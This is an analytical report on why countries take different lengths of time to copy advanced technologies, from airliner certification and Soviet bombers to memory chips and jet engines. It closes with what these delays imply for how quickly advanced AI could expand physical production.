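An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has issued a type certificate. A foreign airline usually needs its own country's authority to accept the aircraft too. The most influential authorities are the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

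Both require the manufacturer to consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. The worse the consequence, the rarer the failure has to be. No single failure may be able to destroy the aircraft, and any combination of failures that could do so must be "extremely improbable", which the authorities take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

Nobody can show that by flying. By the rule that governs engine tests, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without an accident to be 95 percent sure, which is a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for a thousand years. It has to build the case from smaller pieces. Suppose that an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, either of which can move the controls, and that tests show each one failing once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

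10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is comfortably rare enough. But suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, such as a burst engine throwing metal through two pipes that run side by side. The chance is then about

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

or a hundred times too high. So the manufacturer has to show where every pipe runs, what could reach it, and what the pilots would see and do.

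A stolen drawing shows where Concorde's pipes ran, but not which routes the designers rejected or what happened on the test rig, and those test results would be evidence about Concorde, not about the aircraft being built. Buying an approved part is more useful because the supplier can provide test results for it, but they don't cover the part's effect on everything around it. Little of this is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, because most of the evidence is written down once somebody has tested the particular aircraft. But deciding which tests to run and which surprises to look for takes experience, and Comac had little.

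COMAC's smaller jet, the ARJ21 (now the C909), took six years to get from its first flight in 2008 to Chinese certification. The C919 took five years and five months, while the Airbus A320 took one year, in 1987–88. China's regulator was also learning how to certify airliners, so it caused some of the delay.

An airliner can also lose its certificate. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal at take-off, a tyre burst, and the debris led to a fuel leak and a fire that killed 113 people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Concorde Redemption* quotes the chairman of Britain's aviation authority as saying that "tire debris alone is thought to have led to this catastrophic accident". The rules forbid a design in which one failure can destroy the aircraft, so the authority grounded Concorde after 24 years of service. It flew passengers again late in 2001, with lined fuel tanks and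 stronger tyres.

The Soviet authority certified the Tu-144 on 29 October 1977, three days before its first passenger flight, although the test airframe had cracked the year before. The authority was in a poor position to refuse, because it answered to the same government as the factory and there was an anniversary deadline to meet.

### Europe examines the C919

Comac wants EASA's certificate so that it can sell the C919 abroad. It has not applied to the FAA, according to HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定*. In 2025 EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said the process would take three to six years, which means it would finish between 2028 and 2031. He expected Comac to succeed.

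Flight tests are the third of EASA's four certification stages. The pilots stall the aircraft, fly it to its limits and take it into bad weather. An EASA pilot flew a C919 from Shanghai in November 2025. Unnamed sources told HK01 that the checks had found no hardware faults, but had found software problems in how the crew and the aircraft interact, which needed small corrections. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, reported that by July 2026 the flights were nearly over and the assessment had not changed. Chen's sources, also unnamed, did not know when EASA would issue the certificate.

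Some of the remaining evidence takes time in service to gather. The oldest C919s had their first heavy maintenance inspections, called C-checks, in mid-2026. Chen (2026), in *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*, says that Comac expects the inspections to supply data on the aircraft's durability. Even the most skilled engineers could not have produced these data in 2023, because the aircraft had not yet flown enough. A larger fleet would have produced them faster, so the missed delivery targets also left Comac with less evidence.

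Little published so far supports the suspicion that the European agency is taking its time because the C919 competes with Airbus. Airlines outside Europe also care about the certificate. A Malaysia Aviation Group executive said that Western approval would improve the C919's chances (quoted in Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). Countries can also accept China's own certificate, and Nigeria has considered doing its own certification. The C919 made its first international flight in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026).

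### Building everything or buying the hard parts

The Tu-144 took 14 years to carry its first paying passengers, and the C919 took 15. That looks quick for the Soviet engineers, because the Tu-144 was among the most difficult aircraft anyone had attempted and Concorde took 13 years. The Chinese engineers look slow, since Airbus got the first A320 from launch to service in four years and the C919 entered service seven years after the A320neo, which uses a version of the same engine.

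China's route was slower and more dependent on foreign suppliers, but it produced an aircraft that airlines can use every day. CFM had already tested the LEAP engine, which was flying on Airbus and Boeing jets, so thousands of flights a day were revealing faults that Comac would otherwise have had to find itself. The Soviet Union had no such fleet to learn from. It also had less choice than the comparison implies, because it asked for Western engine controls and could not get them.

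China's dependence will be hard to end. If Comac replaces the LEAP with the Chinese CJ-1000A, it will no longer need American licences, but the authorities will want new evidence for every failure involving the engine. A European certificate for the present C919 would not cover the re-engined aircraft.

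## Why some countries catch up faster than others

Within three years of receiving some British jet engines, the Soviet Union was making copies in quantity without a licence. China had a licence for a later British engine and took 34 years to make it wholly from Chinese parts. Samsung caught up with the best makers of memory chips eight years after deciding to try. The Soviet bloc's second generation of copied IBM computers trailed the originals by as much as its first. Economists usually explain such differences by how far behind a country starts, what its people already know, and how fast the leaders are moving. A more recent explanation is that some products have become too complex to copy quickly.

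### The advantages of backwardness

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron disputed the Marxist idea that poor countries simply follow the path of rich ones. He thought industry in a backward country could grow faster than it had in rich countries and take a different form. Such a country can borrow technology that others paid to invent, but it may lack capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs and have to find substitutes for them.

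*Alexander Gerschenkron: A Latecomer Who Emerged Victorious* (Fishlow 2003), a review essay, explains that Gerschenkron thought the contrast between progress abroad and stagnation at home created political pressure for new institutions. Britain had industrialised through markets. Germany formed large banks to supply capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took a more direct role. The more backward the country, the more it tended to build large plants, use a lot of machinery, and favour producer goods such as steel over consumer goods. Its government also had to hold consumption down more harshly to pay for this investment.

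Historians dispute how much the German banks contributed. In lecture notes, Munro says that they financed very large fixed investments but can hardly be credited with all of Germany's industrialisation. The evidence for Russia is better. *Financing Late Industrialization* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) studies the period from 1892 to 1903, when the finance minister Sergei Witte had the State Bank lend heavily to industry. The bank put its branches in provincial capitals for administrative reasons, and branch managers tended to lend to people in their own circles. A factory's distance from a branch is therefore a rough measure of its access to credit.

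Suesse and Grigoriadis compare the factory censuses of 1890 and 1908 and estimate that moving a factory 87 kilometres further from a branch of Russia's State Bank would have cut its revenue growth by about 13 percent of the average. The factory would also have added 8.9 fewer horsepower of machinery, against an average gain of 58. Distance made no significant difference to machinery where a commercial bank operated nearby. This is consistent with Gerschenkron's idea that the state can substitute for missing private banks. The study cannot show whether the State Bank's loans were worth their cost, much of which fell on poor taxpayers.

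South Korea's chip industry fits Gerschenkron's theory well. Korea lacked the large, rich home market that a government institute thought chip making needed. Samsung sold abroad instead, and its other businesses covered the chip losses, much as a patient bank might have done. Ironmaking at Kamaishi fits less well. The Japanese state started with large furnaces and gave up, and a merchant then succeeded by starting with small ones. The Soviet state could direct as much money and labour to microchips as it wanted, but never reached the frontier. Fishlow criticises Gerschenkron for giving too little weight to failures and for saying too little about the interests that control an interventionist state.

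### Social capability

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained why a country that is behind might grow faster. When a leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine, it gains 20 years of technical progress. A follower's 20-year-old machine may already have been 20 years out of date when the factory installed it, so replacing it with the best available one gains 40 years. If machines improve by 2 percent a year, the leader's new machine is 49 percent better than the old one and the follower's is 121 percent better.

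Many poor countries stay poor, so a backlog of unused technology cannot be enough for a country to catch up. Abramovitz argued that a country also needs "social capability", which includes technical education, experience of running large enterprises, and financial institutions that can raise capital on a large scale. Countries that are technologically behind but socially advanced should therefore grow fastest.

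His evidence was output per hour worked in 16 countries from 1870 to 1979. The spread among the 15 countries other than the United States, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.5 to 0.15. He also ranked all 16 by productivity in 1870 and by growth over the next 109 years. The correlation between the rankings was −0.97, close to the −1 that would mean the least productive country grew fastest, the next least productive second fastest, and so on.

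The tendency for less productive countries to grow faster was much weaker in some periods than in others. The correlation between a country's initial productivity and its later growth was −0.59 between 1870 and 1913, but +0.48 between 1938 and 1950, when war damage hit the poorer countries hardest. Between 1950 and 1979 it was −0.92. Abramovitz attributed the post-war surge to large technological gaps, better-prepared workforces and firms, and favourable conditions such as open markets and steady investment. A country with the ability to catch up could therefore wait decades for the right conditions.

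The sample contains only countries that became rich, and Abramovitz warned that a wider one would probably not show the same convergence. Errors in the early figures also exaggerate the correlation, because a country whose 1870 productivity is underestimated will seem to have grown faster than it did. Even within this group, the followers had on average made no net gain on the United States by 1979. Abramovitz thought this was partly because the most productive new methods had suited a country with a huge market and plentiful land and minerals.

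The main weakness of social capability as an explanation is that, in Abramovitz's words, "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". Saying that South Korea must have had it because South Korea succeeded is circular, so researchers need to name the capability before looking at the result. One candidate is the ability of organisations to adapt to change, which Abramovitz distinguished from being good at exploiting an existing technology. Soviet industry was good at exploiting existing technology, which was enough to copy one bomber but not to keep up with chips, which kept changing.

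### What a firm already knows

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, asked a similar question about firms. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows.

Their explanation starts with memory. People learn by linking new facts to things they already understand, so students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. In a firm, one expert who follows outside developments is not enough, because colleagues need some of the same background to understand what the expert tells them. Some of the knowledge a firm needs is about the firm itself, such as its routines and who can solve a particular problem. New recruits lack this knowledge, so a firm cannot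 gain absorptive capacity just by hiring.

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, a condition Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout". The firm no longer recognises which developments matter, and catching up becomes more expensive.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory by combining a survey of research managers with data on research spending in the mid-1970s by 1,719 business units of American firms. They assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science, which is closer to its needs. If research helps a firm to learn from others as well as to invent, firms should spend more on it where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. In one version of the analysis, each extra point of relevance that managers gave a basic science, on a seven-point scale, was associated with higher research spending, by 0.19 percent of sales. For an applied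 science, spending was lower by 0.08 percent of sales. Firms behaved as if research helped them to learn, but the study did not measure how fast they learned.

Samsung and Hyundai entered memory chips in the same year, but Samsung already had nine years of experience in semiconductors. Hyundai struggled for longer, though it also made poor choices of product and design. China's steel plants also fit the theory that prior knowledge helps firms absorb new technology. Plants that received Soviet machines without training were much less likely to adopt continuous casting than plants that also received training. Cohen and Levinthal had warned that practice makes a firm better at what it already does without preparing it for something new.

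Hyundai's shipyard is hard to square with the idea that firms need related experience to absorb foreign know-how. The company had never built a ship, yet it delivered a supertanker 31 months after breaking ground on the yard. It had managed large construction projects, which may count as related experience. But if building roads prepares a firm to build tankers, it is hard to say in advance which experience would not count. Japan's Rapidus is a current test of lockout, the idea that those who fall too far behind may be unable to catch up. Japan had fallen several generations behind in logic chips before IBM agreed to teach the company. Rapidus has made working transistors but has not yet shown that it can make them in volume.

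### The speed of the frontier

None of these accounts predicts how many years behind a follower will stay. A model by Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, does. Let T be the technology of the frontier, which improves at a constant rate λ, and let A be the technology the follower uses. The follower improves at the rate

growth rate of A = φ × (T − A) / A

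where φ is higher in a country with a better-educated population. If φ is 5 percent, the follower closes 5 percent of the gap each year, while the leader keeps opening it again.

A follower that starts far behind at first grows faster than the leader, because T − A is large compared with A. As it gets closer its growth slows, until it is growing at the same rate as the frontier. Setting the growth rate equal to λ gives

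φ × (T/A − 1) = λ

T/A = 1 + λ/φ

The frontier is then ahead by a constant ratio. To turn the ratio into years, suppose that the frontier was at the follower's present level τ years ago. It has since grown by a factor of e^(λτ), which must equal T/A, so

τ = ln(1 + λ/φ) / λ

The table applies these formulas to a slow industry and a fast one. Growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, means doubling about every two years, which is roughly the pace of progress in chips. The 2 percent figure is illustrative of a mature industry such as steel.

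| Frontier growth (λ) | Follower's catch-up rate (φ) | Frontier ÷ follower (T/A) | Lag in years (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.4 | 17 |
| 2% | 20% | 1.1 | 5 |
| 35% | 5% | 8 | 6 |
| 35% | 20% | 2.75 | 3 |

A chipmaker with the same ability to learn as a steelmaker trails its industry's leader by fewer years but is much worse off. A steelworks 17 years behind still has about 70 percent of the leader's productivity, and low wages or a tariff can make up the difference. A chipmaker six years behind has an eighth of the leader's performance, which no plausible saving on wages can offset. This helps explain how a steelworks like Yawata could survive years of losses and become profitable, while Soviet computers fell so far short of Western ones. Soviet computers lagged by seven to eight years, which amounts to a roughly 14-fold gap in performance when performance grows 35 percent a year.

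In the model, a follower whose lag stays constant is improving as fast as the leader. SMIC almost did this when it stayed four to five years behind TSMC.

Education alone cannot explain how quickly Samsung caught up. Its lag in memory chips fell from four years with the 64K chip in 1983 to a year or less with the 4M chip in 1989. Memory chip capacity quadruples about every three years, or grows about 46 percent a year. If each lag is treated as settled, the formula implies that φ rose from about 9 percent to nearly 80 percent in six years, faster than any country's schooling improves. Samsung hired engineers from American firms, invested heavily and learned from each generation of chips, so φ must also reflect what a firm does.

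A second limitation of the model is that the follower can approach the frontier but never pass it, yet Japanese firms, Samsung and TSMC all did. Japanese firms got ahead by starting on the next generation of chips before they had mastered the current one. Abramovitz noticed the same weakness in the simple idea of catch-up, which cannot explain why the United States overtook Britain. He suggested that a country's social capability may grow as it catches up, so that it reaches the frontier better prepared than the leader.

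### Complexity and the J-20

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a 45-year lag behind a frontier growing at 2 percent a year corresponds to a catch-up rate, φ, of about 1.4 percent a year, though the comparison is rough because inventions take time to come into general use.

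These are lags in using a technology, and a country can start using mobile phones by importing handsets. Learning to make an advanced product may have become harder even as buying one has become easier. Gilli and Gilli make this argument about weapons, reporting that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. With more parts, there are more ways for them to interfere with one another. Engineers learn to find and fix such faults by working on similar systems, and much of that experience stays within their organisations. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, a state now needs far more absorptive capacity before it can use a stolen design.

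The two main cases are a battleship and a stealth fighter. Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 and made earlier battleships obsolete, but Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, but it did not yet have the engines its designers wanted.

The two cases differ in the imitating country as well as the product. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading makers of steel and machinery, whereas China was well behind the United States in aviation when it began work on a stealth fighter. Abramovitz, like Cohen and Levinthal, would have expected Germany to be quicker even if the two products had been equally complex.

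The number of parts is also a poor guide to difficulty. Stalin ordered a copy of the B-29, which had about 105,000 parts, and Soviet engineers flew one 23 months later. China built its first high-speed trains, also complicated machines, 28 months after ordering them from a willing seller. A fighter's engine has far fewer parts than the whole aircraft, yet the engine has held Chinese fighters back longest. The delay seems to depend more on the component that is hardest to make and on how long engineers must run it before its faults appear.

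Since Gilli and Gilli published their article in 2019, China has begun fitting its own engines to the J-20 in place of Russian ones. The most powerful of them, the WS-15, reached a production aircraft 20 years after the F-22 entered service with the American engines designed for it. The J-20's progress suggests that an imitator can build a stealth fighter, but the long wait for its engine supports Gilli and Gilli's claim that copying such a weapon is slow.

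## How much of each delay was thinking, building or institutions

China's J-20 fighter flew for years without the engine its designers wanted. Engineers spent part of that wait working out how to make better turbine blades, part of it casting blades and running engines, and part of it short of money. Better calculations would have shortened the first part but would not have made a furnace cool faster or restored a lost budget. The delays in other industries divide in the same way:

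- Cognitive delay is time spent working out what to do, such as analysing a sample, calculating loads or choosing the next experiment.
- Physical delay is time taken by building, machining, transport and testing, including the wait for metal to cool or an engine to finish its hours.
- Institutional delay is time spent waiting for decisions, money, permits, suppliers or customers.

### Rules for dividing the time

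This section assigns each month of delay to the kind of work that would have ended the wait sooner if it had gone faster. The time POSCO spent with a site for its steelworks but no lender counts as institutional delay, and the time Soviet engineers spent waiting to see whether a blade would stretch counts as physical delay. Some cases need a more specific rule.

- A lack of money counts as institutional, even if the work that stopped was an experiment.
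- A supplier that refuses to sell causes institutional delay. If nobody in the country can make the part yet, the delay is cognitive or physical.
- Drafting counts as thinking, even when it occupies a thousand people. Measuring and weighing a captured part counts as physical work.

Trial and error on the shop floor is both cognitive and physical. The time it takes is roughly

trial time = n × t / k

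where n is the number of trials, t is the length of each, and k is how many run at once. Better thinking cuts n, because engineers who understand the process can skip hopeless attempts. It does not cut t. Tanaka Chobei's ironworkers at Kamaishi needed 49 furnace runs over 22 months, or about two weeks a run. If they had understood their furnace well enough to succeed on the tenth run, they would have finished in four and a half months, but each run would still have taken two weeks.

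Money and equipment let a firm run more trials at once. Samsung investigated several possible causes of a low yield in parallel, which saved months without requiring better ideas. The time saved this way is limited because engineers often need the result of one trial before they can design the next.

### Adding the parts together

If the three kinds of delay follow one another, the total time is

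T = C/s + P/r + I

C is thinking time and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. P is the time spent on physical trials and construction, r is the factor by which that time falls, and I is institutional time. Suppose a copy takes 60 months, of which 20 are thinking, 25 are physical trials and construction, and 15 are institutional time.

| Change | Thinking | Physical | Institutional | Total (months) |
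|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 2 | 25 | 15 | 42 |
| Thinking 10 times faster, physical time cut to a third | 2 | 8.3 | 15 | About 25 |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Making the thinking ten times faster saves 18 months, and making it infinitely fast saves only two more. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The 40-month floor is too high, however, if better thinking also reduces the number of trials. Suppose 15 of the 25 physical months are trials and ten are construction. If engineers need only a fifth as many trials, physical time falls to 13 months, which makes r about 1.9. If thinking is also ten times faster, the total is 30 months. The result depends heavily on how much of P is trials rather than construction.

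### The Tu-4's 23 months

According to Von Hardesty, as reported by CBS News, Tupolev's team finished designing the Soviet copy of the B-29 in one year and produced aircraft in the second. Taken literally, that means thinking (C) took 12 months, building (P) took 11 and institutions (I) added none. Thinking ten times faster would have cut the time to first flight from 23 months to about 12, and instant thinking would have cut it to 11.

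This split is approximate. Part of the first year was spent dismantling the aircraft and measuring and weighing its parts. If that took half the year, C is only six months and the floor rises to 17. C could also be longer than estimated, because some design questions may still have been open in the second year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a full-scale mock-up was ready only in late summer 1946, several months after the Kazan factory received the drawings.

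The physical work, too, was already unusually fast. According to the same article, everyone at Kazan worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. That is 84 to 98 hours, about double a 48-hour week. A factory on ordinary hours would have needed much longer.

Institutional time is near zero only because the delay is counted from Stalin's order. The first intact B-29 had landed almost 11 months earlier. Counted from that landing, the delay was about 34 months, and nearly a third of it passed before anyone had orders to copy the aircraft. Navy pilots made useful test flights during part of that wait.

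### Why overlapping tasks break the sum

Tasks in real projects overlap, so adding up the time each one takes exaggerates the total. This can also make it seem that speeding up one task would shorten the project when it would not. Suppose a state wants to build a factory and make its first product, and the work has four parts.

- Permits and finance take 10 months and must come before construction.
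- Construction takes 18 months.
- Design takes 12 months and can start at once.
- Trial production takes 8 months and needs both the finished design and the finished factory.

These tasks add up to 48 months, but the project takes 36. Critical-path analysis calculates the project's length by working out which tasks must wait for others and finding the chain that takes longest. Here that chain is permits, construction and trial production. The design is ready 16 months before the factory, so designing ten times faster would not shorten the project, although the simple formula implies a saving of nearly 11 months.

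The critical path can also change. If permits take two months and construction six, the factory is ready in month 8, before the design is finished. The project then takes 20 months, and faster design would cut it to 16.

POSCO records that the government chose its site on 30 June 1967 and that construction began on 1 April 1970, 33 months later. While the company looked for money, its engineers were training in Japan and Japanese steelmakers were working on the plans. The financing agreement came in December 1969, according to Korea University's slides, and construction followed within about four months. A faster design team could therefore have saved four months at most, unless a better first plan would have persuaded the original lenders.

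Samsung deliberately ran its tasks in parallel. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in 1983 Lee Byung-chul put a different person in charge of each main task, including design, the production process, machinery, finance, sales, water and power, and checked their progress at daily meetings. Japanese firms had worked on several generations of chips at once, with two company laboratories preparing 64K and 256K chips for production while their joint laboratory studied the basic technology for a 1M chip. Tupolev's team managed its overlapping tasks on paper, with a dispatcher who filled out four cards for every part on order, according to Smithsonian magazine.

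### How long the physical work takes

Physical processes have durations that engineers can measure, and these give a check on claims that a delay was unavoidable.

| Process | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Building a chip plant, 1990–2020 | 682 days on average |
| Processing a batch of wafers | About 40 days (28 nm) to 85 days (7 nm) |
| Raising yield and output on a new chip process | About 24 weeks |
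| Packaging and testing finished chips | Up to 6 weeks |
| Endurance test for a jet engine | At least 150 hours |
| Building the first stage at Pohang | 39 months |
| Bringing that stage to full output | 4 months |

The figure for chip plants is the average time from the start of construction to the start of production. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) calculated it from 635 new plants. Japan was fastest at 584 days and Southeast Asia slowest at 781. *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, gives a similar 18 to 24 months.

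Even construction time depends partly on institutions, as the differences between countries show. Exyte, a company that builds chip plants, told Semiconductor Digest that a plant takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permits and design to the first wafers. A very large one in Taiwan took about 20 months. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the slower American pace to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock building. Permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large American plant, according to a presidential advisory council cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

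American plants took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s on VerWey's measure, which starts when construction does, so permits obtained beforehand cannot explain the whole slowdown. Over the same period the number of new American plants fell from 55 to 22, so builders may have lost practice. Newer plants may also be harder to build. Samsung built a plant in six months in 1983, which suggests that a determined firm could cut construction time to a third or less of the usual figure, though modern plants are far more complicated.

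The time it takes to process wafers limits how quickly chipmakers can learn. Each mask layer takes a day to a day and a half, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017), and a 7-nanometre chip has 80 or more layers. Engineers who waited for each batch to finish before starting the next would get about four results a year. They can instead overlap batches and inspect wafers partway through, but some faults appear only at the end.

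Wafers spend most of those days waiting for busy machines. A factory could speed up its experiments by leaving machines partly idle, but each chip would then cost much more. Better machines would also save time. An ASML manager expected EUV lithography to cut at least a month per batch at 7 nanometres. ASML sells EUV machines, so he had a reason to overstate the saving, but if he was right, SMIC gets its results more slowly than rivals that use EUV.

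The figures of 24 weeks for improving a new process and six for packaging come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by the engineering website EmbeddedRelated, and apply to established chipmakers. CXMT, which had no earlier generation of its own to build on, took years.

The American Code of Federal Regulations requires an engine to complete a six-hour test sequence 25 times, which would take just over six days without a break. The repeated rounds of casting and running blades that slowed Chinese engine development took far longer.

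The Korea Times (2011) reports that the Pohang steelworks reached full production four months after it opened, eight months sooner than expected. Workers who had already run a mill in Japan presumably made fewer mistakes.

### The cases compared

Years in the table are rounded to whole numbers, and most are counted from the decision to copy or from the contract. The column for the largest part of each delay separates trials from construction, because better thinking can reduce the number of trials. High confidence means dated events separate the parts of the delay, medium means the dates need some interpretation, and low means the assignment is mostly a judgement.

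| Case | First unit | Volume | Parity | Lag at the end | Willing teachers | Largest part of delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 4 | Not known | Not known | 4 | No | Construction (fissile material) | Low |
| Yawata steelworks | 5 | 8 | Not known | Not known | At first | Construction | Medium |
| Stalingrad tractor works | 1 | 3 | Not known | Not known | Yes | Trials | Low |
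| Tu-4 bomber | 2 | 4 | Never | 5 | No | Thinking and construction | Medium |
| Soviet Nene and Derwent engines | 1 | 2–3 | Never | 3 | Brief visit | Trials | Medium |
| China's Spey engine | Not comparable | 30–34 | Never | Over 40 | Partly | Trials and institutions | Low |
| China's WS-15 engine | 22–32 | 26–35 | Not shown | 20 | No | Trials and institutions | Low |
| Soviet-bloc ES computers | 5–8 | Not known | Never | 7–8 | No | Thinking, then institutions | Low |
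| East German memory chip | 2 | Never | Never | 2 | No | Trials | Medium |
| POSCO steelworks | 5 | 6 | Not known | Not known | Yes | Construction | High |
| Hyundai tankers | 3 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Yes | Construction | Medium |
| Japanese memory chips | 3 | Not known | 3 or 25 | None | Licences | Trials | Low |
| Samsung memory chips | 1 | 2 | 8 | None | Yes | Trials | Medium |
| Taiwan's foundries | 2 | 2 | 25 | None | Yes | Trials | Low |
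| SMIC from 2017 | 2 (14 nm) | 6 (7 nm) | Not yet | 5 | Hired | Trials and institutions | Low |
| CXMT memory chips | 3 | 7 | Not yet | 2 | Hired | Trials | Low |
| Chinese EUV machine | 6 | Not yet | Not yet | 24 | Hired | Trials | Low |
| Chinese high-speed trains | 2 | Not known | 13 | None | Yes | Construction | Medium |
| Tu-144 airliner | 5 | Never | Never | 2 (to first passengers) | No | Trials | Low |
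| C919 airliner | 9 | Not yet | Not yet | 7 | Suppliers | Unclear | Low |

Trials are the largest part of the delay, alone or jointly, in 12 of the 20 cases. They take the longest in chips and engines, where a finished product shows little about how the factory made it. In steel, ships and trains, where the latecomer could buy a proven design and learn from people who had used it, most of the delay is construction. Thinking is the largest part in only two cases, the Tu-4 and the ES computers. The computers are the clearest exception to the idea that codified knowledge is quick to absorb, because IBM's software took years to adapt.

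Teachers made little difference to the time needed for a first unit. Leaving aside the WS-15, programmes without them took two to eight years, and those with willing teachers took one to five. The gap is in the later columns, where all four cases with a known date of parity had licences or teachers. But most of the programmes without either were in the Soviet bloc, which also lacked foreign customers and cheap access to Western equipment, so teachers do not explain the whole gap.

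The lags before parity are less certain than they appear in the table. *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), a blog post, dates Samsung's 4M memory chip to 1988 and puts it six months behind the leaders. But ETRI says the United States and Japan had 4M prototypes by 1985, which would make the lag about three years. The six-month figure may refer to chips closer to sale.

The engine rows were the hardest to classify. The WS-10, the WS-15's predecessor, was short of money from 1992 to 1997, about five of the roughly 14 years before its first reported flight. Under the rule above, those five years are institutional. But with more money in the other nine years, the programme might have tested several blade designs at once, and in the record, time lost to underfunding looks the same as slow trials. If underfunding explains all the apparent slowness in those years, the engine's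 delay was mainly institutional, and the published dates can't rule this out.

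## What the delays imply for advanced AI

In most of these cases the slowest part was trials, which engineers had to run because nobody could tell them the answer. An advanced AI could do the engineers' thinking much faster, but a jet engine would still have to run for its test hours. Forecasters disagree about how much this would slow AI down. Some expect machines to take over physical production within several years of AI matching human thought, and others expect it to take decades.

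### Forecasts of a fast build-out

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines an AI that can do any remote job at a competitive cost. Binder, who studies risks from AI at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that it could also operate robots, because remote jobs demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. People already perform surgery and build underwater structures through remote-controlled machines, so machines can do skilled physical work when someone competent controls them.

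Many remote jobs depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, so an AI that could do every remote job would already be good at acquiring it. Once one copy of the AI had learned how a difficult furnace behaves, its developer could in principle pass that knowledge to every other copy.

Binder estimates the speed of growth from 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots did the work, far more output could go into building factories and robots, and Binder calculates that production would double about every year, or in under two years with construction time included. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

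That is the pace of an already automated economy. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough note, predicts that physical growth will start later than growth in AI's abilities and be slower at first. Data on physical tasks are scarcer and more expensive to collect. Developers can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it is trained, while building millions of robots takes years.

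In Forethought's first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Forethought guesses that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these would multiply output by twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten. Robot factories would come next, and the number of robots would at first double roughly every year, whereas the latest doubling took six years.

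Forethought's figure of a tenfold gain looks optimistic beside the results of good teaching in China's steel industry, where Soviet training had raised output by about 19 percent after 20 years. The Soviet experts went home, while an AI could keep teaching every worker indefinitely, but the gap between the two figures is very large.

### Sceptical views

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI has its effects when people put it to use, which requires workers to learn new habits and organisations and laws to change. They say a cleverer AI would not remove these obstacles. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.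 In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the effects will come "over a period of decades, not months or years".

Tacit knowledge is a small part of their case. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their original essay as saying that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". Most of their argument is about what this report has called institutional delay, and businesses that install robots do face a lot of it. An expert quoted in The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026) says a robotic warehouse can take three years to plan, because the owner needs an accurate forecast of demand to justify the cost. The American supermarket chain Kroger said in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses. Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness*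 calls law and regulation the main obstacle to such technologies, though it was written to launch a campaign for looser rules.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay rapid growth without preventing it, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks rapid growth will never happen, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know how long it will have to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

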